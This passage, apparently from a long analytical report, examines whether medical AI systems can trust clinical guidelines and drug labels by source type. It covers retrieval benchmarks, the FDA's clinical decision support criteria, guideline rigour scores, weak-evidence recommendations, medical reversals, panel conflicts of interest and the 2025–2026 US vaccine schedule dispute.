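| Checking medical decisions | 100 | 60.9 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Average | | 79.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 79.6 |

Most of Qwen's improvement comes from the test on medical decisions. Across the other five tests, its average rose only from 82.8 to 83.3. The researchers created the decisions test from dialogues that GPT-4 simulated and physicians reviewed, and they wrote search rules specifically for it. The large gain probably reflects those rules more than the quality of the documents.

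Two other retrieval methods used the same 41,504 documents. Ordinary vector search produced averages of 79.5 for Qwen and 77.3 for GPT-4o, almost the same as with no documents. A conventional knowledge graph produced 76.3 and 74.2, so both models did worse with the trusted documents than without them. Performance seems to depend heavily on how a system processes its documents, even when it treats all of them as reliable.

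The researchers didn't compare their system with a version that used grades or with one that had weaker documents in its corpus, so these tests can't show whether skipping the grading did harm.

### Four premises

A full version of the argument would need four premises:

1. A guideline panel or regulator appraises the evidence before it issues the document.
2. The resulting document is reliable.
3. Its statements stay reliable after software cuts them into passages or turns them into graph entries.
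4. The documents cover the questions that people ask.

If all this is true, the argument goes, a system can skip grading.

Dou and colleagues' reason for trusting guidelines, that they summarise physicians' cases, is weak. Doctors who prescribed encainide also had many cases to summarise, and that did not make their judgement reliable. People using GRADE take the best estimate of each effect from a study, ideally a systematic review, according to BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference from the publisher of the *BMJ*. If guidelines did summarise physicians' cases, they would belong near the bottom of the evidence pyramid, alongside case reports.

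The sentence may just be loosely worded. Builders can better defend trusting guidelines and drug labels by pointing out that many guideline panels formally appraise studies and that regulators review trial data. This defence is stronger for some documents than others, because panels vary in how carefully they work and a regulator's approval may not answer a doctor's question.

Skipping grading is sensible if it means not repeating work that a panel has already done, but the four premises, even if all true, don't support leaving the panel's grade out of the answer. A reliable guideline can contain a conditional recommendation based on very low certainty evidence, and it is reliable partly because the panel states how weak that evidence is.

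Dou and colleagues also provide some evidence that reliable information can become unreliable when an LLM extracts it. In a sample of 200 exam questions, the conventional knowledge graph led to 21 wrong answers. For 14 of these, GPT-4o judged the graph's search results better than those of the other two methods, but the researchers found seriously misleading information in all 14. One question was about a disc bulging straight back between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae. The graph included the statement that a problem at this level usually compresses the L5 nerve root, but the LLM that built the graph had left out the condition that this is more likely when the disc bulges to one side.

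Dou and colleagues seem to make a similar mistake in their own error analysis. An exam question asked for the best treatment for a heart attack within six hours of onset. The system chose clot-dissolving drugs, but the official answer was a stent. They say the system missed that these drugs are only for patients within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, but the passage they present as the correct source is about stroke. For heart attacks, guidelines generally allow clot-dissolving drugs for up to 12 hours when doctors can't place a stent in time. The stroke passage may be reliable, but it doesn't support a rule about heart attacks.

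### Gaps in the documents

Dou and colleagues analysed the system's errors in a random sample of 50 questions from the medical licensing exam. They attribute about 73% of the errors to missing documents and 6.7% to poor retrieval. The number of errors was probably small, because the percentages match 11 and 1 out of 15, and no whole number out of 50 gives 6.7%.

Many of the missing documents also covered topics a doctor wouldn't look up in a guideline. The researchers mention national health policy and biochemistry, and one of their example questions is how many molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, come from breaking down one glucose unit of glycogen. The 73% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often guidelines and labels would fail a practising doctor, though they could still fail on a question like the one about corvadine.

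The team then checked 200 exam questions by hand to make sure the documents contained the answers. On these questions, the hypergraph raised the score from 91.0% to 94.5% for the medical exam and from 90.5% to 95.0% for the pharmacist exam. These gains were much larger than Qwen's on the full exams, so it matters whether the documents contain the answers. But even when they did, about one answer in twenty was wrong.

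A gap does less harm if the system can detect it. The researchers had Qwen models of five sizes rate how complete the retrieved evidence was for questions they had answered incorrectly. Models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an LLM) often rated it incomplete or irrelevant, while smaller models tended to rate it highly complete. A system built on one of the larger models could use these ratings to decide when to tell the doctor that it has no good source.

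Coverage is a problem for commercial products too. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* is a systematic review of 11 evaluations of OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that gives clinicians written answers with references. The tool did best in structured situations where guidelines apply, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Guidelines also differ between countries. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), of the University of Toronto's libraries, found in their review *OpenEvidence* that the tool often assumed the user practised in the United States. Canadian users had to specify their country to get more relevant results.

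### The case for relying on the issuer

There are better arguments for trusting sources by type than the one in Dou and colleagues' paper. One is that grading every item would take too long. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 806,495 pieces of evidence, the job would take about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, and proper grading would take far longer. OpenEvidence notes in a press release (2026) that formal graded reviews such as Cochrane's exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians face.

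The issuer may also know things that the software can't find out. The FDA, for example, knew about unfavourable antidepressant trials that never appeared in journals. An LLM that graded the published papers itself could easily replace a well-informed judgement with a worse one.

Guidelines and labels also have named issuers. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can find out which society made it, read its methods and report a mistake. In the United States, a drug's manufacturer is legally responsible for the content of its label. A doctor who follows a national guideline can cite it in their defense if a patient sues. A decision based on a software company's private ranking formula would be harder to defend. Martyniuk and McNeil found that UpToDate lists its authors and their disclosures, while OpenEvidence's answers have no such list.

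Guidelines and drug labels also have the advantage of being revised. A search can still return a 1985 journal article recommending encainide, but publishers of guidelines and labels issue new versions when the evidence changes, so an operator can replace the old advice in the corpus. This depends on the publisher revising promptly and the operator loading the new version.

These are good reasons to prefer guidelines and labels to an unsorted collection of papers, but weaker reasons to omit grades that already exist. If a guideline prints "1C" beside a recommendation, the software only has to keep those two characters with the passage, which takes almost no effort.

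### What US regulators accept

Builders in the United States have a legal reason to use recognised sources. Software that helps doctors choose treatments can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need FDA permission to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempted some of this software in 2016. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued the new document later that month.

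The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, whether or not that information is about a patient. It must support recommendations to health professionals, not patients. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

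The FDA lists guidelines and approved drug labels as examples of acceptable medical information, along with peer-reviewed studies, textbooks and recommendations from government agencies. It also refers to "well-understood and accepted sources", which include clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed literature and authoritative consensus documents. In one example, software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings remains under FDA oversight if nobody can verify that its information comes from such sources. For drug interactions, the FDA recommends a direct link to a trusted, current source such as DailyMed, a public database of drug labels.

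This trust is based largely on the type of source. The FDA places guidelines and peer-reviewed studies in the same category as information independently verified as accurate and reliable. A builder who uses only guidelines and labels can therefore meet the condition on medical information fairly easily, but so can one who uses journal articles, including weak ones. For example, the report on forty women who took corvadine could appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

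The requirement for independent review is more demanding. The FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, such as by giving a guideline's date or version, and describe the quality and robustness of the underlying studies. In one example, software suggests treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines that contain enough information about how the panel developed them and which clinical studies support the recommendations. In another, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of studies and gives the doctor a short summary of each study's strength, including the number of patients, the outcomes, and whether it was randomised or had a comparison group.

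The FDA accepts guidelines as a source but still expects doctors to be able to see the evidence behind the advice, because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. This problem is known as automation bias, and the FDA considers it worse when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check anything. The document is not legally binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

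### Restricting a search to guideline sites

Limiting an AI system to recognised sources can improve its answers. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck and colleagues (2025) asked three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, 130 neurology questions, of which half asked for facts and half described a patient. Each model answered every question four times while searching the open web, then four more times while searching only two websites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The researchers call this restriction whitelisting. They also put the questions to OpenEvidence, which uses its own index of medical literature.

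Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, neurology sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | 82.5% | |

Sonar, the weakest model, improved most. On the open web, 11.7% of its answers were wrong, and whitelisting cut that share by about a third. For the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from answers that would otherwise have been inaccurate. Sonar's odds of a better rating were half as high when it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings were not significantly linked to source type. The researchers ran the test in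 March 2025, and today's stronger models may benefit less from whitelisting.

The experiment is also somewhat circular, because Masanneck and colleagues wrote the questions from the academy's guidelines and then restricted the search to the sites that publish those guidelines. They acknowledge that this may have contributed to the gains, but point out that they paraphrased some of the questions and that no system got a perfect score. They also argue that the main benefit probably came from using authoritative sources in general, since OpenEvidence, which searches a much broader literature, performed similarly.

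The scores don't support that last argument very well. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, which was closer to the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web than to their scores with whitelisting. If any authoritative literature were enough, one might expect OpenEvidence to score nearer 88%, though it may also run on a different LLM. The researchers suggest a better test, asking the same questions with the search restricted to European neurology guidelines.

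The questions came from the guidelines, so a correct answer was essentially one that agreed with them. The experiment is good evidence that whitelisting helps a system find and follow a guideline, but not that the guideline is right. The whitelist also filtered by web address, and one of the addresses hosts a family of journals, so a small study in one of them would have passed as easily as a guideline.

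### Journal rank and recency

Products that search journals as well as guidelines need a way to choose among millions of papers. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes three labels the company attached to its references. "Highly Relevant" means its retrieval algorithm found evidence that could directly answer the question. "Top Journal" means the paper appeared in a highly regarded journal, such as *The Lancet*. "New Research" means the paper came out within the past year. The report on forty women could earn all three labels in a search about corvadine if *The Lancet* published it next month.

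*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined the references the tool gave for 150 standard prompts. It gave 4,979 citations, about 33 per prompt, which is far more than a busy doctor could read. The researchers confirmed no fabricated references, though three abstracts had attribution errors. This is reassuring because hallucinated citations have been a common problem with LLMs. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals, but a paper's date and a journal's rank don't show whether a study had a comparison group. The researchers also didn't test whether the references supported the answers.

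Journal rank does carry some information. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* compared journals' impact factors, which measure how often their articles are cited by other papers, with the share of their articles cited in reference works for doctors. The two were significantly correlated in 12 of the 18 specialties. On a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly, the correlation was 0.86 in rheumatology but only 0.39 in dermatology. Some of the correlation may arise because people who write reference works probably pay more attention to famous journals.

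Recency is a reasonable guide when a new guideline replaces an old one, but less so for research, where later trials often fail to repeat an early result. Martyniuk and McNeil compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate on a question about cervical screening guidelines. About half of OpenEvidence's references were from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's. When they ran the same OpenEvidence search a month later, it returned 23 references instead of 13. The comparison covered a single question, and screening advice changes, so newer references may have been appropriate.

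Contracts also affect what a product can cite. Martyniuk and McNeil report that OpenEvidence, according to its chief executive, began with free material from the US government, including the FDA, and later added licensed sources. By April 2026, it had agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes cancer guidelines. A contract with a journal gives a company access to everything the journal publishes, including case reports and small early studies, though Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, another review of the product, write that its partnerships with prominent journals "ensure content of the highest quality".

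In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the evidence behind an answer. The company acknowledged in its announcement that AI systems tend to "gloss over differences in the quality" of their sources when they summarise several at once. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes a scale from A for the strongest evidence to D for case reports, laboratory research and reasoning from mechanism, with U for answers the system can't grade.

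Even this scale relies partly on source type. An answer can get an A if it rests on randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations. Applied literally, that definition would give an A to an answer recommending plasma for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull, even though the evidence for that recommendation is weak.

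## Clinical guidelines as a trusted source

A medical AI system can rely on a guideline instead of checking the evidence itself only if the panel that wrote the guideline checked the evidence and reported what it found. Some panels do this thoroughly, while others barely describe how they searched for studies. Even a careful panel may have little good research to work with.

### How a panel makes a guideline

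The Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, set out eight standards for developing guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The report recommends that panels include experts in research methods, clinicians, and people from the groups the guideline would affect, including at least one current or former patient and a patient advocate. Members should declare their financial interests before they join. Those with conflicts of interest should be a minority, the chair should have none, and funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

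The panel then defines its questions. For corvadine, it might ask whether doctors should offer the drug in the first trimester when other treatments have failed. According to slides that the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) presented at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026), reviewers next search for relevant studies, assess their quality and combine the findings. The panel uses this systematic review to estimate the net benefit, considers it in context, and makes a strong recommendation, a conditional one or none at all. The society's 2025 guideline work took about six months, even with a rapid version of the process.

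Under the 2011 standards, the panel should publish its reasoning with each recommendation, including the benefits and harms, ratings of the evidence and of the recommendation's strength, and the role of opinion and values. Outside reviewers comment on a draft. The final document should give the dates of the evidence search and the next review, and someone should monitor new research until then.

The Institute of Medicine found that guidelines varied substantially when groups had no standard way to develop them, and that structured procedures were more likely to produce good guidelines.

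### Scoring guidelines with AGREE II

AGREE II is the usual tool for checking how well a panel did this work. It has 23 items in six domains, and reviewers score each item from 1 to 7. They then convert the points in each domain to a percentage:

Domain score = (points given − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100%

Rigour of development, which has eight items, is the domain that matters most here. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*) used it to assess 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published 47, and the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) published the other 29.

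| Item (scored from 1 to 7) | ESC | ACC/AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search for evidence | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Criteria for selecting evidence | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Strengths and limits of the evidence | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Method for reaching recommendations | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weighing benefits and harms | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Link between recommendations and evidence | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| External review | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Procedure for updating | 1.0 | 2.7 |

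The totals were 24.0 out of 56 for the European guidelines and 36.2 for the American ones. Since the lowest possible total is 8, these convert to 33% and 59%. The panels for 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not report a systematic literature search. These panels link their advice to studies, but readers can't tell whether they looked for studies that contradicted it.

Scores in other fields vary widely. In *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, 11 guidelines scored between 19% and 92% for rigour, with a mean of 51%. Guidelines on self-care for heart disease averaged 78% in *Quality appraisal and descriptive analysis of clinical practice guidelines*, though eight scored below 60%. Different reviewers produced these scores, so small differences between fields mean little.

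Reviewers also disagree about what score is good enough. The review of attention deficit guidelines used a cut-off of 60%. *Evaluation of Clinical Practice Guidelines on Timing and Onset of Labour*, a review of advice on gestational diabetes, rejected guidelines only if they scored below 30% for rigour. The average European heart guideline would miss the 60% cut-off but narrowly pass the 30% one.

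A high score shows that a panel worked carefully and documented what it did, but the evidence may still be weak, because even a perfect search may turn up only small, flawed studies.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

A guideline is a type of document rather than a level of evidence, so the same page can contain one recommendation supported by several large trials and another supported only by the panel's opinion.

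Heart guidelines label the strength of the evidence behind their recommendations. Level A means several randomised trials or one large one, level B means a single trial or observational studies, and level C means expert opinion only. In *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) counted these labels in 51 guidelines that were current at the time. Gomes and colleagues later did the same for 76 guidelines, some of which were in the earlier count.

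| Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, current in 2019 | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| ESC, current in 2019 | 3,399 | 14.2% | 54.8% |
| Both, 2013 to 2024 | 10,923 | 14.1% | 46.0% |

Panels' strong recommendations are only slightly more likely than their others to rest on good trials. Among recommendations that a doctor "should" or "should not" do something, Fanaroff and colleagues found level A evidence behind 12.9% in the American guidelines and 21.3% in the European ones. When panels revised their guidelines, the median share of level A recommendations fell from 11.7% to 9.0% in the American guidelines and from 17.6% to 15.1% in the European ones. In the 2024 guidelines that Gomes and colleagues examined, the share was still only about 16%.

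The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) puts a guideline recommendation in category 1 if it has high-level evidence and the panel agrees. Desai, Go and Poonacha (2021), in *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines*, found that 7% of 1,818 recommendations were in category 1 in 2019, compared with 6% in 2010. Another 87% were in category 2A, meaning the evidence was weaker but the panel still agreed. None of the screening or surveillance recommendations were in category 1.

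The share of category 1 recommendations varies widely between cancers. Noy, Rich and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations*, studied 761 NCCN recommendations on radiation and found that 9.7% overall were in category 1. The share was 33% for cervical cancer and 31% for breast cancer, but zero for pancreatic cancer, melanoma and three other groups.

MDedge's *Evidence for Infectious Disease Guidelines Often Is Weak* reports that only 14% of 4,218 recommendations in 41 IDSA guidelines had top-level evidence, such as a randomised trial, and more than half had only expert opinion or descriptive studies. Greiner, Essex and Wheeler (2021) examined 29 IDSA guidelines from 2012 to 2019 and found that 54% of the recommendations were based on low-quality research.

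These figures make guidelines look somewhat worse than they are. Level B includes some randomised evidence, which supported about a quarter of the level B recommendations in newer ACC/AHA guidelines. Counting recommendations also gives each one the same weight, although doctors use some every day and others rarely. General cardiology had the largest share of level A recommendations, while valve disease and heart defects present from birth, which fewer doctors treat, had the smallest.

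The evidence levels can also be too high. European panels assigned level A to a larger share of their recommendations than American panels did, but rarely reported a systematic search. Without one, a panel can truthfully write "A" after finding two favourable trials and missing a third that showed no benefit.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each of the five situations in which GRADE allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence.

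| Situation | Example of a strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| The patient may die, and the treatment might help | Use amphotericin, a toxic drug, for a fungal infection that has spread through the body |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is well established | Don't inject anaesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery when drops are available |
| Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Treat a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria with antibiotics, not radiation or surgery |
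| Good evidence shows equal benefit, and one option may be riskier or costlier | Don't give thyroid hormone to adults with a very mildly underactive thyroid |
| The benefit is uncertain, and the harm could be catastrophic | Don't combine blood thinners with antiplatelet drugs in stable coronary disease |

Three of the five examples advise against a treatment, and a fourth favours the gentler option. Only the first is a strong recommendation for a risky treatment because it might work.

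Panels don't keep to these situations. Yao and colleagues examined 1,434 ACC/AHA recommendations and 1,094 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). When the evidence was of low quality, the heart panels made a strong recommendation 46% of the time and the cancer panels 30%. About 90% of these strong recommendations from the heart panels, and 77% of those from the cancer panels, favoured doing something.

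Two reviewers then judged whether each one fitted any of GRADE's five situations. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* applied the same check to guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine and to a comparison group of guidelines developed with GRADE.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on weak evidence | Share that fitted GRADE's exceptions |
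|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA | 232 | 11% |
| ASCO | 122 | 33% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 504 | 4% |
| Developed with GRADE | 104 | 88% |

The last row suggests that panels can follow the rule when they work within GRADE. But a recommendation can break the rule and still be sensible. For example, Yao and colleagues classed as inappropriate a recommendation that doctors calculate a patient's risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with the patient. Nobody is likely to run a trial in which half the patients don't hear about their risks. Many panels now label such advice a "good practice statement" and leave it ungraded, which is more honest than attaching a strong grade to an expert's opinion.

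Other counts show the same pattern. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in a set of national guidelines had low or very low certainty evidence or no studies. Some of these were in guidelines for emergencies, where GRADE is most permissive about strong recommendations based on weak evidence. Healio's *Many ‘strong’ IDSA recommendations based on lower-quality evidence, analysis finds* (2021) describes an analysis of 1,042 IDSA recommendations, in which 72% were strong and nearly half of the strong ones had lower-quality evidence. If OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade gave an A to every strong recommendation in these guidelines, as its definition allows, hundreds of those A grades would be based on weak evidence.

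Panels don't have to make strong recommendations when the evidence is weak. *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* examined 128 recommendations. None had high-quality evidence and 60% had very low quality evidence, but only 12.5% were strong. Sepsis kills quickly, so the panels could often have used GRADE's first exception, which allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in life-threatening situations.

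### Medical reversals

Weak evidence matters partly because trials do not always confirm what experts believe. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) read 3,017 trials of medical practices in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, mostly published between 2003 and 2017. They identified 396 medical reversals, which they define as cases where a randomised trial finds an established practice no better than an earlier or lesser one.

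Reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but many of those trials tested new treatments and so couldn't lead to a reversal. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, 24% led to a reversal. That rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and famous journals favor surprising results. In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covered cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, the corresponding figure was 13%.

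Guidelines had endorsed some of these practices. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in patients' legs, although few trials had tested the stockings in stroke patients. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 people, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1%. An AI system that cited the guidelines before the trial would have accurately reported an authoritative source while recommending a treatment that did more harm than good.

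Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals in the catalogue. For the rest, Herrera-Perez and colleagues found either inconclusive reviews or none. They also counted a practice as established if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, so many of the 396 practices may never have been in a guideline.

Some of the catalogue's reversals may be wrong. It lists yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because the trial found no statistically significant difference in deaths from breast cancer. Women offered screening had 17% fewer of these deaths, with a 95% interval from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the result is still compatible with a large benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave a B grade to screening every two years from the age of 40. A trial that fails to show a benefit may be too small to detect one, so a system that treated every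 such trial as a refutation could reject practices that work.

### Two guidelines for the same patient

Trusting a source because it is a clinical guideline doesn't settle what to do when guidelines from two respected American organisations disagree. Suppose a 55-year-old man has a result of 2.8 nanograms per millilitre on a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. The American Cancer Society's 2010 guideline advises men with a result of 2.5 or more to repeat the test every year, but the American Urological Association's 2023 guideline recommends screening every two to four years at his age.

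*Guideline of guidelines*, a review of 11 guidelines on repeating PSA tests, gives the urologists' guideline 83% for rigour and the cancer society's 31%. The cancer society's guideline also scores 0% for editorial independence, which covers how fully a panel reports its funding and conflicts of interest. A zero means the reviewers found no adequate disclosure, not that they found bias.

The scores and dates are good reasons to prefer the urologists' advice, but the panels may also have had different values. More frequent testing finds some cancers earlier but leads to more biopsies that find nothing dangerous. A man who dreads missing a cancer could reasonably choose the yearly test. The most useful answer would give both intervals and explain the trade-off, which a system can't do if it retrieves only one guideline.

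### Old versions

Another reversal shows how a guideline can mislead after its publisher has replaced it. American and British colleges of obstetricians used to support delivering a baby immediately if the mother's waters broke before labour between 34 and 37 weeks of pregnancy, to prevent infection. A trial published in *The Lancet* then compared immediate delivery with waiting. About 2% of babies in the immediate-delivery group and 3% in the waiting group had a bloodstream infection, a difference that chance could easily explain. The babies delivered immediately had more trouble breathing and more often needed a ventilator.

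In its 2020 bulletin, the American college accepts either approach, but its earlier bulletins remain in journal archives. Old and new bulletins on the same question have very similar wording, so a similarity search may well return an old one. The old passage will seem just as authoritative as the current advice unless the software records its date and whether a later version exists.

Publishers could make this easier. All 47 European guidelines in the study by Gomes and colleagues got the lowest possible score for describing how and when the panel would update them. Some societies do better. The manual from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases (ESCMID, 2025) has a chapter on who decides when a guideline needs updating and another on living guidelines, in which a panel revises individual recommendations as new evidence appears. This keeps the advice current,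 but a copy in a corpus can go out of date within months.

### Panels with industry ties

NCCN's guidelines influence which cancer treatments American insurers pay for, so drug companies have a strong interest in what its panels decide. Panel members may receive up to $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 from all companies together. These limits cover consulting and speaking fees but not research funding, travel or meals. Within these limits, a panel member could accept $19,000 a year from each of two companies and still vote on their drugs.

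*Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) checked the members of the network's panels for 20 common cancers against a public database of industry payments. Each year, between 0.5% and 5.8% of members exceeded the network's payment limits. One member received more than $560,000 in 2016. Most received very little, and in three of the eight years studied, the median payment that counted towards the limits was zero.

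Enforcement improved after journalists and researchers drew attention to the problem in 2016. In 2014 and 2015, about 84% of members who exceeded the limits stayed on their panels for at least another full year. From 2017 to 2020, 47% did. But 5.5% of the members who joined between 2017 and 2021 had exceeded the limits in the year before they joined, so NCCN seems to have been better at removing conflicted members than at screening them out. The database contains errors, and NCCN has said that about half of the apparent violations come from incorrect or misleading records.

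Saririan and colleagues didn't test whether the payments changed any recommendations, but their results are a reason to look more closely at category 2A, where the panel's agreement makes up for weaker evidence. A conflict of interest can do more damage there than when several large trials agree.

### The dispute over childhood vaccines

In the United States, vaccine advice from government agencies and medical societies has diverged sharply since 2025, yet builders of medical AI systems often treat the two as equally safe sources.

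Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how vaccines used to be licensed and recommended. The FDA reviewed the trials and licensed a vaccine. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts, then advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get it. The committee considered the disease, the vaccine's benefits and safety, and the views of doctors and the public. Representatives of medical societies took part in the evaluation, and the committee's decisions affected insurance coverage.

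In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. He cited a lack of clinical data to support repeated boosters in children. The next month, he dismissed all 17 members of the advisory committee, saying conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in it.

The CDC recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases until January 2026, when it cut the number to 11. It recommended other vaccines, including those against rotavirus, influenza, and hepatitis A and B, only for high-risk groups or left each decision to doctors and parents. The health department argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than comparable countries, that public trust had fallen, and that some vaccines needed better trials.

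The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own schedule in August 2025. It recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months because their risk of severe illness is high. In January 2026 it continued to recommend routine vaccination against the diseases that the CDC had removed from its universal list. The academy argued that the government had no new evidence against these vaccines and that other countries' schedules reflect different disease risks and health systems. Its page for parents, *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), describes the schedule as based on ongoing review of the latest scientific data. Kennedy has pointed out that the academy accepts donations from vaccine makers.

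Other societies issue their own advice. The American Academy of Family Physicians explains its process in *How we make family medicine vaccine recommendations*, and the Council of Medical Specialty Societies collects its members' recommendations in *Clinical Guidance on Immunization*.

The academy recommends the rotavirus vaccine for a healthy two-month-old, while the CDC's January 2026 schedule left the decision to the doctor and parents. Large randomised trials have shown that the vaccine prevents severe disease. Other countries' recommendations reflect their governments' choices and are not evidence of what the vaccine does, so the academy has the better case on the medical evidence. Whether a government should recommend a vaccine for every child also depends on cost and how common the disease is, so countries can reasonably reach different answers.

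A system that uses only government sources would have changed its answer in January 2026 without any new trial of the vaccine, while one that uses only medical societies would have kept its answer but might have left out the change in federal advice, which parents may well ask about. The academy has sued over the federal changes, so a court ruling could change the official schedule again. The answer should give the issuer and date of the advice and state that the two bodies disagree.

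### Keeping the grade with the recommendation

Despite these limitations, a graded guideline is still the best single summary for most clinical questions, because a panel has weighed the benefits against the harms and turned a large literature into advice that a doctor can use. Level A evidence is scarce mainly because there are too few trials. A system that searched journals instead of guidelines would face the same shortage, without a panel's help in interpreting the available evidence.

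Ryan Rodriguez, a pharmacist who commented on the IDSA analysis, told Healio that clinicians "should continue to trust IDSA guidelines as they always have", but should also consider the level of evidence behind each recommendation. Clinicians cannot consider that evidence level if an AI system leaves the grade out of the passage.

Fanaroff and colleagues collected more than 6,000 grades without making any judgements, because heart guidelines print a class and a level beside every recommendation. If the obstetricians' guideline on corvadine graded its advice this way, the LLM could tell the doctor that the society conditionally recommends the drug when other treatments fail, and that the evidence on malformations is of very low certainty. The doctor could then discuss that uncertainty with the patient.

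A grade also has to be kept with the name of its grading scheme, because "2A" has at least three meanings. In an NCCN guideline, it means that the evidence is lower-level but the panel agrees on the recommendation. In an ACC/AHA guideline, "2a" means a recommendation of moderate strength, whatever the quality of the evidence. In guidelines that use 1A for a strong recommendation based on high-quality evidence, "2A" means a weak recommendation based on high-quality evidence. An LLM given only the label could easily present weak evidence to a doctor as strong.

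## Drug labels as a trusted source

The law sets different standards of evidence for different sections of a drug label. Labels have no grades like those beside every recommendation in heart guidelines, but a reader who knows which section a sentence came from can roughly guess how well supported it is.

### Who writes a label

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer drafts the label and the FDA negotiates the wording before approving it. When the FDA approved a new use for the drug leucovorin, it called the text "agreed-upon labeling" in its letter and gave the company 14 days to submit it in a structured electronic format. DailyMed publishes these files, which mark each section with its own code so that software can record whether a sentence came from the indications (the approved uses) or the adverse reactions.

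A drug label binds the manufacturer more than the doctor. A company can't promote a drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved, but doctors may still prescribe it off-label. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* also requires the company to update a label that new information has made inaccurate or misleading.

The European Union's equivalent is the summary of product characteristics, which the company drafts and the European Commission approves on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. National regulators still approve the texts for many older drugs. In China, the company drafts the package insert and the National Medical Products Administration approves it. Dou and colleagues took their drug descriptions from a health website, so a change to an approved insert would have reached their system only after the website copied it.

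### A different standard for each section

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2017) sets out what each section of a modern US label must contain.

| Part of the label | What has to support it |
|---|---|
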